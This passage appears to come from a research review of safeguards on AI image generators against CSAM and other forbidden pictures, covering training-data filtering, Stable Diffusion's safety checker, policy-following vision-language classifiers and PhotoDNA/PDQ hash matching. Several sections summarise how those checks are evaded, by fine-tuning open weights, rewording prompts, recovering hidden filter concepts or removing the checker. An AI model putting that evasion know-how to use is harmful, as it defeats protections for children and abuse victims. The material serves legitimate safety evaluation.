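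The researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM itself, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because these can also affect whether a viewer recognises someone as a child. They trained models similar to Stable Diffusion 1 on each dataset, with and without filtering, using the same starting weights and training method. They trained only the denoising network from scratch and used a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder, as is common.

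A panel of 1,135 people then rated the pictures, with at least three ratings for each. They used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and any rating above zero counted as a success for the attacker.

### What filtering changed

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Child pictures left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
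| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 23% per try, and nine to about 30%. Both rates are far higher than one in 21 million. When the team used software to look for better prompts, the twelve tries fell to nine and the nine fell to seven.

Filtering did change the typical picture a lot. The raters' confidence fell by more than two points on the seven-point scale, and the children in the successful pictures looked at least six years older. The detector may have missed more teenagers than small children, because teenagers are probably harder to tell from adults. This shift does not solve the problem, since a 15-year-old is still a child.

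The older appearance also makes the success rate less certain, because people can easily disagree about whether someone looks 17 or 19. The team averaged the ratings, so a picture that convinced one of three raters counted as a third of a success. A stricter rule would probably have raised the number of tries needed, though not into the millions.

Removing pictures of children from the training data can also make a model worse at drawing permitted subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in LAION-Face had included children. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

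Both filtered models still drew mothers when asked, and the CC3M model did so more reliably than before. But the mothers looked about 12 years older in the CC3M model's pictures and nine years older in the LAION-Face model's. The LAION-Face model also drew women more often as paintings or in other artistic styles. A standard measure of overall picture quality barely reflected these changes. Filtering with detectors that had fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

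### Limited protection for closed services and none for open-weight models

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The filter means users of a closed service need a few more tries, but someone with the files of an open-weight model can cancel that effect by training the model further. After such training, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more tries than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more.

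A better detector would not solve this second problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character released after the model was trained, so the character could not have been in the training data. Neither the character's name nor 20 descriptions of it, each tried five times, produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. In this small test, perfect filtering stopped the prompts but not someone who could change the model.

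This contradicts Thorn's expectation that separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data would make open-source models harder to misuse, even after further training. The experiment is the better evidence on that point. Thorn also expected filtering to reduce the number of abusive pictures generated from innocent prompts, which the experiment did not test. Like erasure, filtering could therefore still help people who use the model unchanged.

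In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says that checks on a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse. It sees a particular problem with open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

### What a picture of a child wearing glasses can show

The filter's immediate task was to stop the models from drawing children, and the proxy is strong evidence that it failed, because the models still drew them. The proxy is much weaker evidence about how many tries it would take to generate CSAM.

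The real number of tries for CSAM could be well above 12, partly because children often wear glasses in ordinary photographs. The detector probably missed some of these pictures, so the filtered models may have learned to combine children and glasses directly from examples. A model trained without any abuse images would have no such examples and would have to combine the two concepts by itself. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy and that a model's abilities may differ between the two.

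A good result on the proxy would not have proved much either, because a filter might stop pictures of children wearing glasses and still leave other combinations possible. Creţu and colleagues add that even needing many tries may not deter offenders, who may be willing to wait for days or share the cost of computing.

Direct tests may become possible in the UK. AISI explains that developers have had to rely on indirect methods because creating CSAM there is illegal in all contexts. In November 2025, the government introduced measures to let a small number of authorised organisations test models under strict conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* presents this testing as a way to make models more robust against offenders. Such tests could show whether glasses were a reasonable proxy.

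### What small models say about large ones

Developers train commercial generators on billions of pictures, far more than either dataset contains. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at that scale, because the detector would miss more pictures and a more capable model would learn more from them. If a dataset had two billion pictures and 7% of them showed children, a detector that finds 93.9% of those would miss about 8.5 million. To miss only 9,800, as in CC3M, it would have to find 99.993%.

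The drop from 12 tries on CC3M to nine on LAION-Face fits this expectation, but it is weak evidence because any of several differences between the datasets could explain it. LAION-Face is larger and consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the detector missed twice as large a share of its pictures of children. By the estimates above, pictures of children made up about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face set and 0.6% of the filtered CC3M set.

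A large company could probably filter better, because it can afford better detectors or more human checking. Detectors have also very likely improved since the team chose theirs. A larger dataset would have more images of playgrounds and mothers left after filtering, although Creţu and colleagues expect some distortion to remain. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on the detectors it tested, but it can't show how well a large company's best filter would work.

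### A generator that had never seen people

An older experiment had a much better result. For *GLIDE* (2021), researchers at OpenAI removed pictures of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols, from several hundred million web pictures, then trained a small generator on the rest. The hostile prompts they tried never produced a recognisable human. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing all people from the training data is enough to stop users from generating people through prompts alone.

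The OpenAI team had an easier detection task because their filter only had to detect people, not distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. They tuned it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, and found no misses when they checked a separate batch of 1,024 pictures by eye.

A low miss rate is probably only part of the explanation. Fewer than 1% of the pictures in the filtered CC3M set showed children, yet the model could still draw them. The set also contained roughly half a million pictures of adults, from which the model had learned about faces, bodies and clothes, and that is most of what a model needs to draw a child. The OpenAI model had almost no pictures of people to learn from.

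It was also a weak model, with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) compared with 3.5 billion in the full version. A model of the same size trained on unfiltered data was much better at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, so some of the apparent safety may have come from poor drawing ability. Failing to find a successful prompt also doesn't prove that none exists.

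The protection also weakened when the researchers combined their generator with a model trained on unfiltered pictures. Together, the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions, though other public models produced them at least as well.

Removing all people from the training data also makes a generator much less useful than removing only children does. The banana service might still be useful without any fruit, but few customers would want a general image generator that can't draw a person. The filtered OpenAI model was worse even at drawing an orange triangle, which the researchers attributed to its smaller dataset.

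## Stable Diffusion's safety checker and later image classifiers

Filtering the training data and erasing concepts can both leave a generator able to draw the forbidden thing. An output classifier checks the finished picture, so it doesn't depend on what the generator can draw or how the user worded the request. If a service bans pictures of bananas, a user can describe a banana in many ways that a prompt filter misses, but any description that works produces a visible banana, which the classifier can look for before the service delivers the picture.

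This argument assumes that the classifier recognises forbidden content in any form and that the user can't remove the classifier. Neither assumption held reliably for the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Later classifiers recognise much more forbidden content, but people who run a generator on their own computers can leave them out just as easily.

### How the 2022 checker works

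The checker uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a developer can measure how well a picture matches a word without training a classifier for that word.

The checker came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the code. When a picture is finished, the checker computes its embedding and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. The measure is cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists of numbers point in more similar directions:

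similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Each concept has its own threshold. If the similarity to any concept is above its threshold, the user gets a black image.

Suppose the banana service uses such a checker and each of its embeddings has only two numbers. The embedding for "banana" is (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.5.

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "banana" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
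| A banana on a table | (4, 3) | 4/5 = 0.80 | Blocked |
| A yellow crescent moon | (3, 4) | 3/5 = 0.60 | Blocked by mistake |
| A market stall with one banana | (5, 12) | 5/13 = 0.38 | Passed by mistake |

No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the moon scores higher than the market stall. A single embedding summarises the whole picture, so it can give too little weight to a detail. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing pictures into parts and checking each one.

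The real thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The checker also stores three "special care" concepts, all describing children. If a picture resembles one of these, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. A picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if the picture also resembled a "special care" concept.

### What the checker covered

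The developers published the embeddings of the 17 concepts but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran long word lists through the same text encoder and compared the results with the published embeddings. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did nothing to stop violence or gore. The special care rule didn't address these either, because it only made the sexual thresholds stricter.

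The checker also blocked pictures that were not explicit. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump in swimwear, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP had apparently learned an unintended association between Trump and the forbidden concepts.

The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid concern but thought the secrecy did more harm, because companies that built on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that they needed a separate check for violence. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the fields for training data and testing contain only "More information needed".

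Rando and colleagues also expected careful selection of training data to be much more effective than any output filter. Later evidence only partly supports this, since Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced about half as many nude pictures as version 1.4.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pictures

Developers can also train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden. Many developers keep CLIP's image encoder and train only a small layer on top of it, while NudeNet is a complete network trained to detect nudity. Classifiers trained on labelled pictures can learn visual patterns that no single word describes, but they cover only the kinds of picture in their training data.

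*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five older classifiers and three general vision-language models on about 10,000 labelled pictures. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83 for pictures from the web and 0.73 for AI-generated ones. NudeNet scored 0.65 on web pictures and 0.60 on generated ones. A classifier trained on generated pictures scored higher on generated pictures (0.82) than on web pictures (0.69). Generated pictures differ from photographs in style and layout, so a classifier for an image generator should be trained on generated examples.

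*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checks with human labels on 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier trained on unsafe images on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that checks text and images for other developers, on 89.2%. The Stable Diffusion checker's score may be low partly because its coverage is narrow and it can't be expected to flag violence.

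An older detector can miss even obvious nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a widely used one on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to see, and the detector found at least one nude element in only 68% to 73% of them. Many studies of concept erasure count successful attacks with such detectors, so their counts can be too low as well as too high.

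### Models that follow a written policy

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. The provider gives the model written rules and asks whether the picture breaks them. If the banana service decides to ban plantains too, it can add a sentence to its policy instead of collecting and labelling pictures of plantains.

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe this flexibility as a major advantage over fixed categories, which require retraining whenever a new kind of harmful picture appears. They found that small vision-language models often did worse than traditional classifiers, so they trained their own specifically for the task. It was 91.3% accurate on 2,863 hand-labelled pictures, most of them AI-generated, which was 15.5% better than GPT-4o, and it ran more than 16 times as fast.

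In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google describes a model of the same name that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a picture violates a policy. The model also gives a score, which lets the provider choose how strict to be. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, the score is

(p_yes^(1/T) + α) / (p_yes^(1/T) + p_no^(1/T) + 2α)

T adjusts how extreme the scores are, and α pulls them toward 0.5 when the model assigns both answers a low probability. With T = 1, α = 0.1, p_yes = 0.6 and p_no = 0.2, the score is 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7. A service would block this picture if its threshold were 0.5 but deliver it if the threshold were 0.8.

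### Recall and false positives by category

Google tested four vision-language models on about 500 generated pictures in each of three categories. The table gives recall and then the false positive rate, both in percent. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and the share of forbidden pictures in each category.

| Model | Sexual | Dangerous | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
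| ShieldGemma 2 | 90 / 8 | 92 / 9 | 90 / 10 |
| LlavaGuard | 99 / 31 | 90 / 39 | 100 / 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 / 29 | 99 / 37 | 100 / 70 |
| Gemma 3 | 88 / 16 | 95 / 61 | 82 / 11 |

"Dangerous" here means encouraging harmful activities, such as building a bomb. GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violent picture, but they also flagged about 70% of the permitted pictures in that category. They would look better than ShieldGemma 2 if judged by recall alone.

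The comparison favours Google's model in several ways. The test pictures were made by the same kind of process as some of its training pictures, the labels followed Google's own policy, and only ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3 had their thresholds optimised. On sexual pictures from *UnsafeBench*, which Google relabelled to fit its policy, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score was 64.2%, compared with 88.6% on Google's own pictures. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.68% for the same model on 1,054 pictures from that category, and suggests that a different threshold, instruction or selection of pictures could explain the gap.

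Hateful pictures are harder to detect. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, an older classifier called Q16 caught 69% of hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of permitted ones. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, caught 86% but wrongly flagged 43% of permitted pictures. 58 hateful pictures got past both, so combining the two would help less than if their errors were independent.

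*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared older classifiers, commercial services and vision-language models on 5,439 forbidden and 6,000 permitted generated pictures. The rates below combine all types of forbidden picture.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
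| OpenAI Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o did much better than the rest. If only 1,000 out of a million pictures were forbidden, GPT-4o would catch 864 of them but also block about 29,000 permitted ones. Azure would catch 214 and block about 1,200 permitted ones.

OpenAI Moderation's recall of 4.0% is hard to reconcile with its 89.2% agreement with people in the other test. The difference arises partly because the model checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It checks for other categories, such as hate and harassment, only in text. Sex and physical harm made up about a quarter of the prompt collection from which Jin and colleagues drew their test, so even a perfect classifier for those categories might have caught only about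 a quarter of the pictures. That is still far more than 4.0%, and the two teams may also have used the service differently. OpenAI's own performance figures cover only text, so they can't explain the remaining difference.

A low false positive rate can also hide unequal treatment. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) compared false positive rates by gender for similarity-based classifiers and vision-language models. The models differed widely in how strict they were and in which gender they flagged more often.

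### Whether the models follow the policy

A model can recognise nudity well and still fail to apply an exception for medical illustrations. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 265 pictures with several policies, some that permitted it and some that didn't. In the banana service, for example, a model should block a still-life painting of a banana under a policy that bans all bananas, but pass it under one that permits them in still-life paintings.

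The team paired policies that called for opposite decisions on the same picture and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both decisions right. A model that always blocks gets half the decisions right but none of the pairs. The table shows the average results in percent and the time per decision.

| Model | Correct decisions | Correct pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
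| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

People made 89% of the decisions correctly. ShieldGemma 2, which is supposed to follow whatever policy it receives, rarely changed its decision when it should have. The test concentrates on borderline cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model misses forbidden pictures in general, but the result suggests that a provider can't just write a new rule and trust the model to apply it. Many of the models judged nudity and violence more accurately than categories such as private information or protected characters.

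PolicyShiftGuard did best because Song and colleagues trained it on such pairs. Training penalised the model unless its "unsafe" score for a picture was higher, by a set margin, under the policy that forbids the picture than under the one that permits it. Without this penalty, the model's average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Even with it, the model made only 70% of decisions correctly under unfamiliar policies, compared with 86% under policies like those in its training.

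Speed matters because a service may have to check every picture before delivering it. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V took about three seconds and cost about two cents per picture, or $20,000 for a million pictures. Small specialised models are much faster. A provider could check every picture with a quick classifier and send only the doubtful ones to a slower model. The slower model could correct false alarms but could not catch anything the first classifier had confidently passed.

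### What rewording can do against an image classifier

Rewording a prompt can help a forbidden picture get past a classifier that judges only the picture, because different wordings lead to different pictures, and some forbidden pictures are harder to recognise than others.

*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on 36,000 generated NSFW pictures. NSFW means "not safe for work", a label for sexual and other explicit content. The classifiers misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. Prompts rewritten by a specially trained language model made evasion up to six times as likely. On DALL·E 3, rewriting raised the chance of getting a forbidden picture from zero to more than 50%. The failures also appeared in newer systems, including Google's image generator Nano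 Banana and video generator Veo 3.

The starting rate of zero shows that DALL·E 3's safeguards stopped the original requests, so the later successes came from evading them. If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, five attempts give a user more than a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. DALL·E 3 also checks prompts, so the image classifier may not be responsible for the whole increase. The team designed its collection to expose failures, so the miss rates are probably higher than for ordinary forbidden pictures.

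These results disprove the idea that an output check makes wording irrelevant. They don't make it as easy to evade as a prompt filter. To get past a prompt filter, a user can change the words and still get exactly the same picture. An output classifier that has recognised a picture will block it whatever the prompt was, so the user has to find a different picture that the classifier misreads but that still shows what they want. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

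P(the picture is what the user wants) × P(the classifier misses it, given that it is)

Suppose a reworded prompt passes the banana service's prompt filter and produces the desired banana 30% of the time. If the classifier misses 4% of those pictures, 1.2% of attempts succeed. Suppose the user then finds a wording whose pictures the classifier misses 24% of the time, but which produces the desired banana in only 10% of attempts. The success rate is now 2.4%, so a sixfold increase in the miss rate has only doubled the user's chance. This trade-off matters little to someone who would accept almost any banana and much more to someone who wants a particular kind of picture.

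Jin and colleagues found a similar difference between passing the checks and getting a forbidden picture. They combined GPT-4o mini as a prompt filter with the Multihead Detector as an output classifier, and tested the pair against five attack methods on seven generators. With the two methods that evaded the checks most often, about 50% to 59% of prompts passed both checks, but human judges found that only 1% to 8% produced a forbidden picture that got through. Many of the other prompts that passed presumably did so because the picture was harmless. A rate of 8% is still too high to stop a determined user, who would have a 95% chance of success within 36 independent attempts. However, the Multihead Detector caught only about half of the forbidden pictures in the earlier test.

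Qu and colleagues also fooled classifiers by making tiny, calculated changes to the pictures. This is less of a threat to a closed service, where a user can't alter a generated picture before the classifier checks it.

Better classifiers can therefore make evasion much harder, especially when the violation is easy to see in the picture. To do so, they must detect forbidden content about as reliably as the user can. They help less with rules about consent or political deception, because whether a picture breaks those rules depends on facts outside it.

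### When the user controls the checker

The argument for output checks also fails if the user can skip the check. Stable Diffusion's checker is a separate program that runs after the picture is finished, and the generator works without it. Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, and the Erased Stable Diffusion paper by Gandikota and colleagues cites a tutorial from that same month on removing the checker.

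Replacing the 2022 checker with a modern vision-language model would not solve this problem, because benchmark recall figures apply only where the classifier runs, as it does when ChatGPT checks a generated image on OpenAI's servers.

A checker shipped with an open-weight model still protects users from unwanted pictures if they leave it on. False alarms weaken this benefit, because users have a good reason to switch the checker off if it keeps blacking out harmless pictures.

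The checker is also useful to companies and hobbyists who offer an open-weight model through a website, since their visitors can't remove it. CompVis' model card lists 100 hosted applications that use the 2022 checker. Operators who also want to block violence need to add other checks.

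## PhotoDNA and PDQ, which match images against lists of known ones

Hash matching compares a picture's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of images that people have already identified as forbidden. An output classifier doesn't use such a list, so it evaluates even a known image from scratch. Two widely used hashes are PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, and PDQ, which Facebook released to the public in 2019.

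Neither hash depends on how the user worded the prompt, but both can find only pictures that are already on a list.

### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches are not a practical concern. However, changing even one pixel in a photograph produces a very different hash, so a copy that a website has compressed no longer matches the original.

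A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so it can still recognise the compressed copy, but it also makes more mistakes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the method compares whole pictures, not the objects in them. The method may therefore match two very similar photographs of different bananas, but it should not match two very different photographs of the same banana.

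### How PDQ works

Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, announced the release of PDQ so that smaller developers and nonprofits could use it too. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it, which removes fine detail.
2. Describe the small picture as a mixture of wave patterns, and keep 256 numbers that measure the broadest ones. These capture the coarse layout of light and dark.
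3. Replace each number with 1 if it is above the median of all 256, and with 0 if it isn't.
4. Compare two pictures by counting the positions where their bits differ.

Here is the same calculation with eight numbers instead of 256. The median is 5 in each row.

| Picture | Numbers | Hash | Bits that differ from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana | 9, 2, 7, 1, 5.2, 3, 8, 4.8 | 10101010 | 0 |
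| A compressed copy | 9, 2, 7, 1, 4.9, 3, 8, 5.1 | 10100011 | 2 |
| A bicycle | 2, 3, 8, 9, 7, 1, 4, 6 | 00111001 | 4 |

Compression changed two numbers slightly, and both were close to the median, so two bits flipped. The bicycle's hash differs in half the bits, as two random hashes do on average.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, used 250,000 photographs to measure how much ordinary edits, such as compression and resizing, change an image's hash. On average, heavy compression changed 2.4 of the 256 bits in a PDQ hash, enlargement changed 6, and reduction to a small thumbnail changed 18. The hashes of a few copies changed far more, so no sensible threshold would catch every copy.

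### Working out the threshold

The provider sets how many bits two images' hashes can differ by and still count as a match. The documentation for one version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, cites a recommended limit of 31 bits.

To see how strict this is, suppose that each bit of two unrelated hashes agrees or differs like the toss of a fair coin. On average, 128 of the 256 bits differ, with a standard deviation of

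√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

The threshold of 31 is 97 bits below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. The exact chance that two unrelated hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer is

P(31 or fewer) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. A service that compared a billion pictures with ten million listed hashes would make 10¹⁶ comparisons. The expected number of chance matches would be about 10⁻²¹, which is zero for all practical purposes.

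### Why real pictures match by accident more often

The coin-toss model describes typical pairs of pictures very well. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs from a million photographs, and the two hashes in a pair differed by an average of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2.

The model is less accurate for the closest pairs, which are the ones that cause false matches. It predicts that the closest of 50 million pairs will differ in about 84 bits, but the closest real pair differed in only 10. That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. In a separate sample of 12.5 million pairs of compressed pictures, the model predicted about 86 bits for the closest pair, and the actual difference was 64. A difference of 64 bits is still well above the threshold, but real photographs clearly produce more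 close pairs than coin tosses would.

One reason is that photographs often share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so the bits in their hashes are not independent. Added material can have the same effect. When the researchers put the same watermark on every picture, the closest unrelated pair differed in 52 bits.

Some pictures also contain too little detail for a useful hash. PDQ therefore computes a quality score, and its developers recommend discarding hashes that score 49 or less. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and lists abuse images, has had trouble with grids, a type of preview image whose hashes sometimes match simple repeating patterns. One such hash on a list could cause many false matches, even if the hashes of an average pair of pictures are far too different to match.

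### What is public about PhotoDNA

Microsoft says PhotoDNA converts a picture to shades of grey, divides it into a grid and computes numbers for each square. Microsoft has not disclosed the full method, and companies need a licence to use it.

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public information. The program shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it computes four numbers from 0 to 255 that describe how brightness changes across and down the square. The hash therefore has 144 numbers, and the usual way to compare two hashes a and b is the straight-line distance between them:

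d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

If every number differs by 10, the distance is √(144 × 100) = 120. If every number differs by 20, it is 240.

Steinebach knew of no official threshold, so he tried several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA recognised over 99% of compressed and resized copies and made no false matches. At 250, it recognised all the copies, but 0.3% of the photographs also matched a different one. In a larger collection, the closest pairs included photographs taken moments apart. PhotoDNA can therefore find similar pictures as well as copies, which may help an investigator but is a problem when a match triggers an automatic ban.

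Steinebach also mentions a claim by NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is below one in a trillion. He suspects this figure partly reflects mathematical assumptions. His own test on the larger collection involved about 96 million comparisons, far too few to confirm such a rate.

The effect of a false-match rate also depends on whether it is measured per comparison or per picture. If a service checks a billion pictures against ten million hashes, a rate of one in a trillion comparisons would produce about 10,000 false matches, while a rate of one in a trillion pictures would probably produce none.

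### Who checks the pictures and keeps the lists

The reliability of a hash list depends on how carefully people decide what to include. NCMEC's analysts review a picture or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list that companies use, according to the organization's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

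The IWF keeps another list. According to its *All-time hash data*, a person grades every item and a separate team checks the assessments. In 2025 the IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos, of which 317,101 were new to it. It also adds its hashes to a British police database.

Companies check images on their own systems against these lists. US law doesn't require them to use NCMEC's list, but once they become aware of suspected CSAM, they must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC then passes the reports to the police.

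Matching works well for images that are shared repeatedly, because one careful review can help companies recognise many later copies. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports. Companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images, fewer than half of which were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

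The system also requires trust in whoever keeps the list. Ofcom points out that outsiders can hardly inspect a list when possessing the original pictures is illegal, so a mistaken entry may be hard to find. Switching to a better hash is also difficult because the old hashes can't be converted, so someone would need the original pictures to compute new ones. The technology works on any subject, and Steinebach notes that anyone who replaced the list could use it to search for other material.

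### Amazon's million false matches

A match is strong evidence only if the threshold is strict. Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to the US Senate that it had scanned public web data for known CSAM before training its AI models. In 2025 it flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them from the data and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them as CSAM, a precision of 0.4%.

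In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a spokesperson said that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" when scanning the data to avoid missing anything. Amazon had scanned "billions" of items, so at most about one permitted item in 1,800 caused a false alarm. Known CSAM was so rare in the data that even this low rate produced about 250 false alarms for every real match.

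This threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data. Losing a million harmless items out of billions hardly matters to a developer, while one missed abuse image could end up in the training set. But it was a poor choice for reports to NCMEC, because the false alarms went to an organisation that has to find children in danger. The reports also contained no information the police could act on. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and changed its system.

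Amazon's reports also misled the public. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how newspapers and politicians took 380,000 of them, from the first half of 2025, as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had ticked the reporting form's only box for generative AI, which covered anything connected to the technology.

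### A newly generated picture is on no list

Suppose the banana service had the hash of every photograph of a banana ever taken. When a user asks for a banana, the generator starts from random noise and draws a new picture. That picture's hash will probably differ from each listed hash in roughly 128 bits, just as the hash of a bicycle picture would, so the service would deliver the picture.

A looser threshold wouldn't solve this. To catch most new pictures of bananas, the service would have to accept differences of about 128 bits, which would also match about half of all unrelated pairs of pictures. PDQ measures the layout of light and dark, which is very weak evidence of whether a picture shows a banana.

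Hash matching therefore can't stop an image generator from delivering a new forbidden picture the first time, however the user words the request. Adding the picture to a list afterwards helps only with copies of it. The same user can ask for another banana and get a picture with a different hash.

### Where matching does help a generator

Many services let users upload a picture for editing and can check the picture before generating anything. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes comparing uploads with a library from the child-safety organisation Thorn and with material that OpenAI's staff have flagged. If the upload matches, the service can refuse the request without interpreting its wording.

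Uploads appear to be a large part of the problem. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 145,000 reports in 2025 in which users had AI process or alter an abuse file without a text prompt, and more than 30,000 in which they uploaded a file and added a prompt to try to generate abuse material. Only about 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. These numbers don't show how many of the uploaded files were already on a list, and they partly reflect what companies look for, since a company that scans uploads will report more of them.

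Matching can also help check training data, and Amazon has used it this way. But it removes only known abuse images, so a model can still produce new ones by combining what it learns from permitted images.

Once someone has confirmed that a generated picture is forbidden, its hash can help stop it from spreading. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the charity identified 4,586 realistic AI-generated abuse images in 2025. The charity adds such images to its ordinary list because British law treats them like photographs. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that NCMEC offers a separate list for AI-generated material.

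These lists depend on people recognising the images as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way.

Hash lists can help with consent, which an output classifier can't determine from the picture, because victims can report the images themselves. Through NCMEC's Take It Down service, people can submit sexual images of themselves from before they were 18, including AI-generated ones. Participating platforms receive only the hashes and can use them to find and remove copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. StopNCII is a similar hash database for victims of intimate image abuse. Both services can help only after someone has made an image and the victim has found out about it.

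### Hash matches compared with classifier scores

With a strict threshold, hash matching should be much more precise than an output classifier. Even Amazon's deliberately loose matching wrongly flagged at most about 0.06% of permitted items, while GPT-4o, the most accurate classifier in the test by Jin and colleagues, wrongly flagged 2.9%. The two tests used very different pictures, but the gap is large. The classifier's advantage is that it can recognise forbidden pictures that nobody has seen before.

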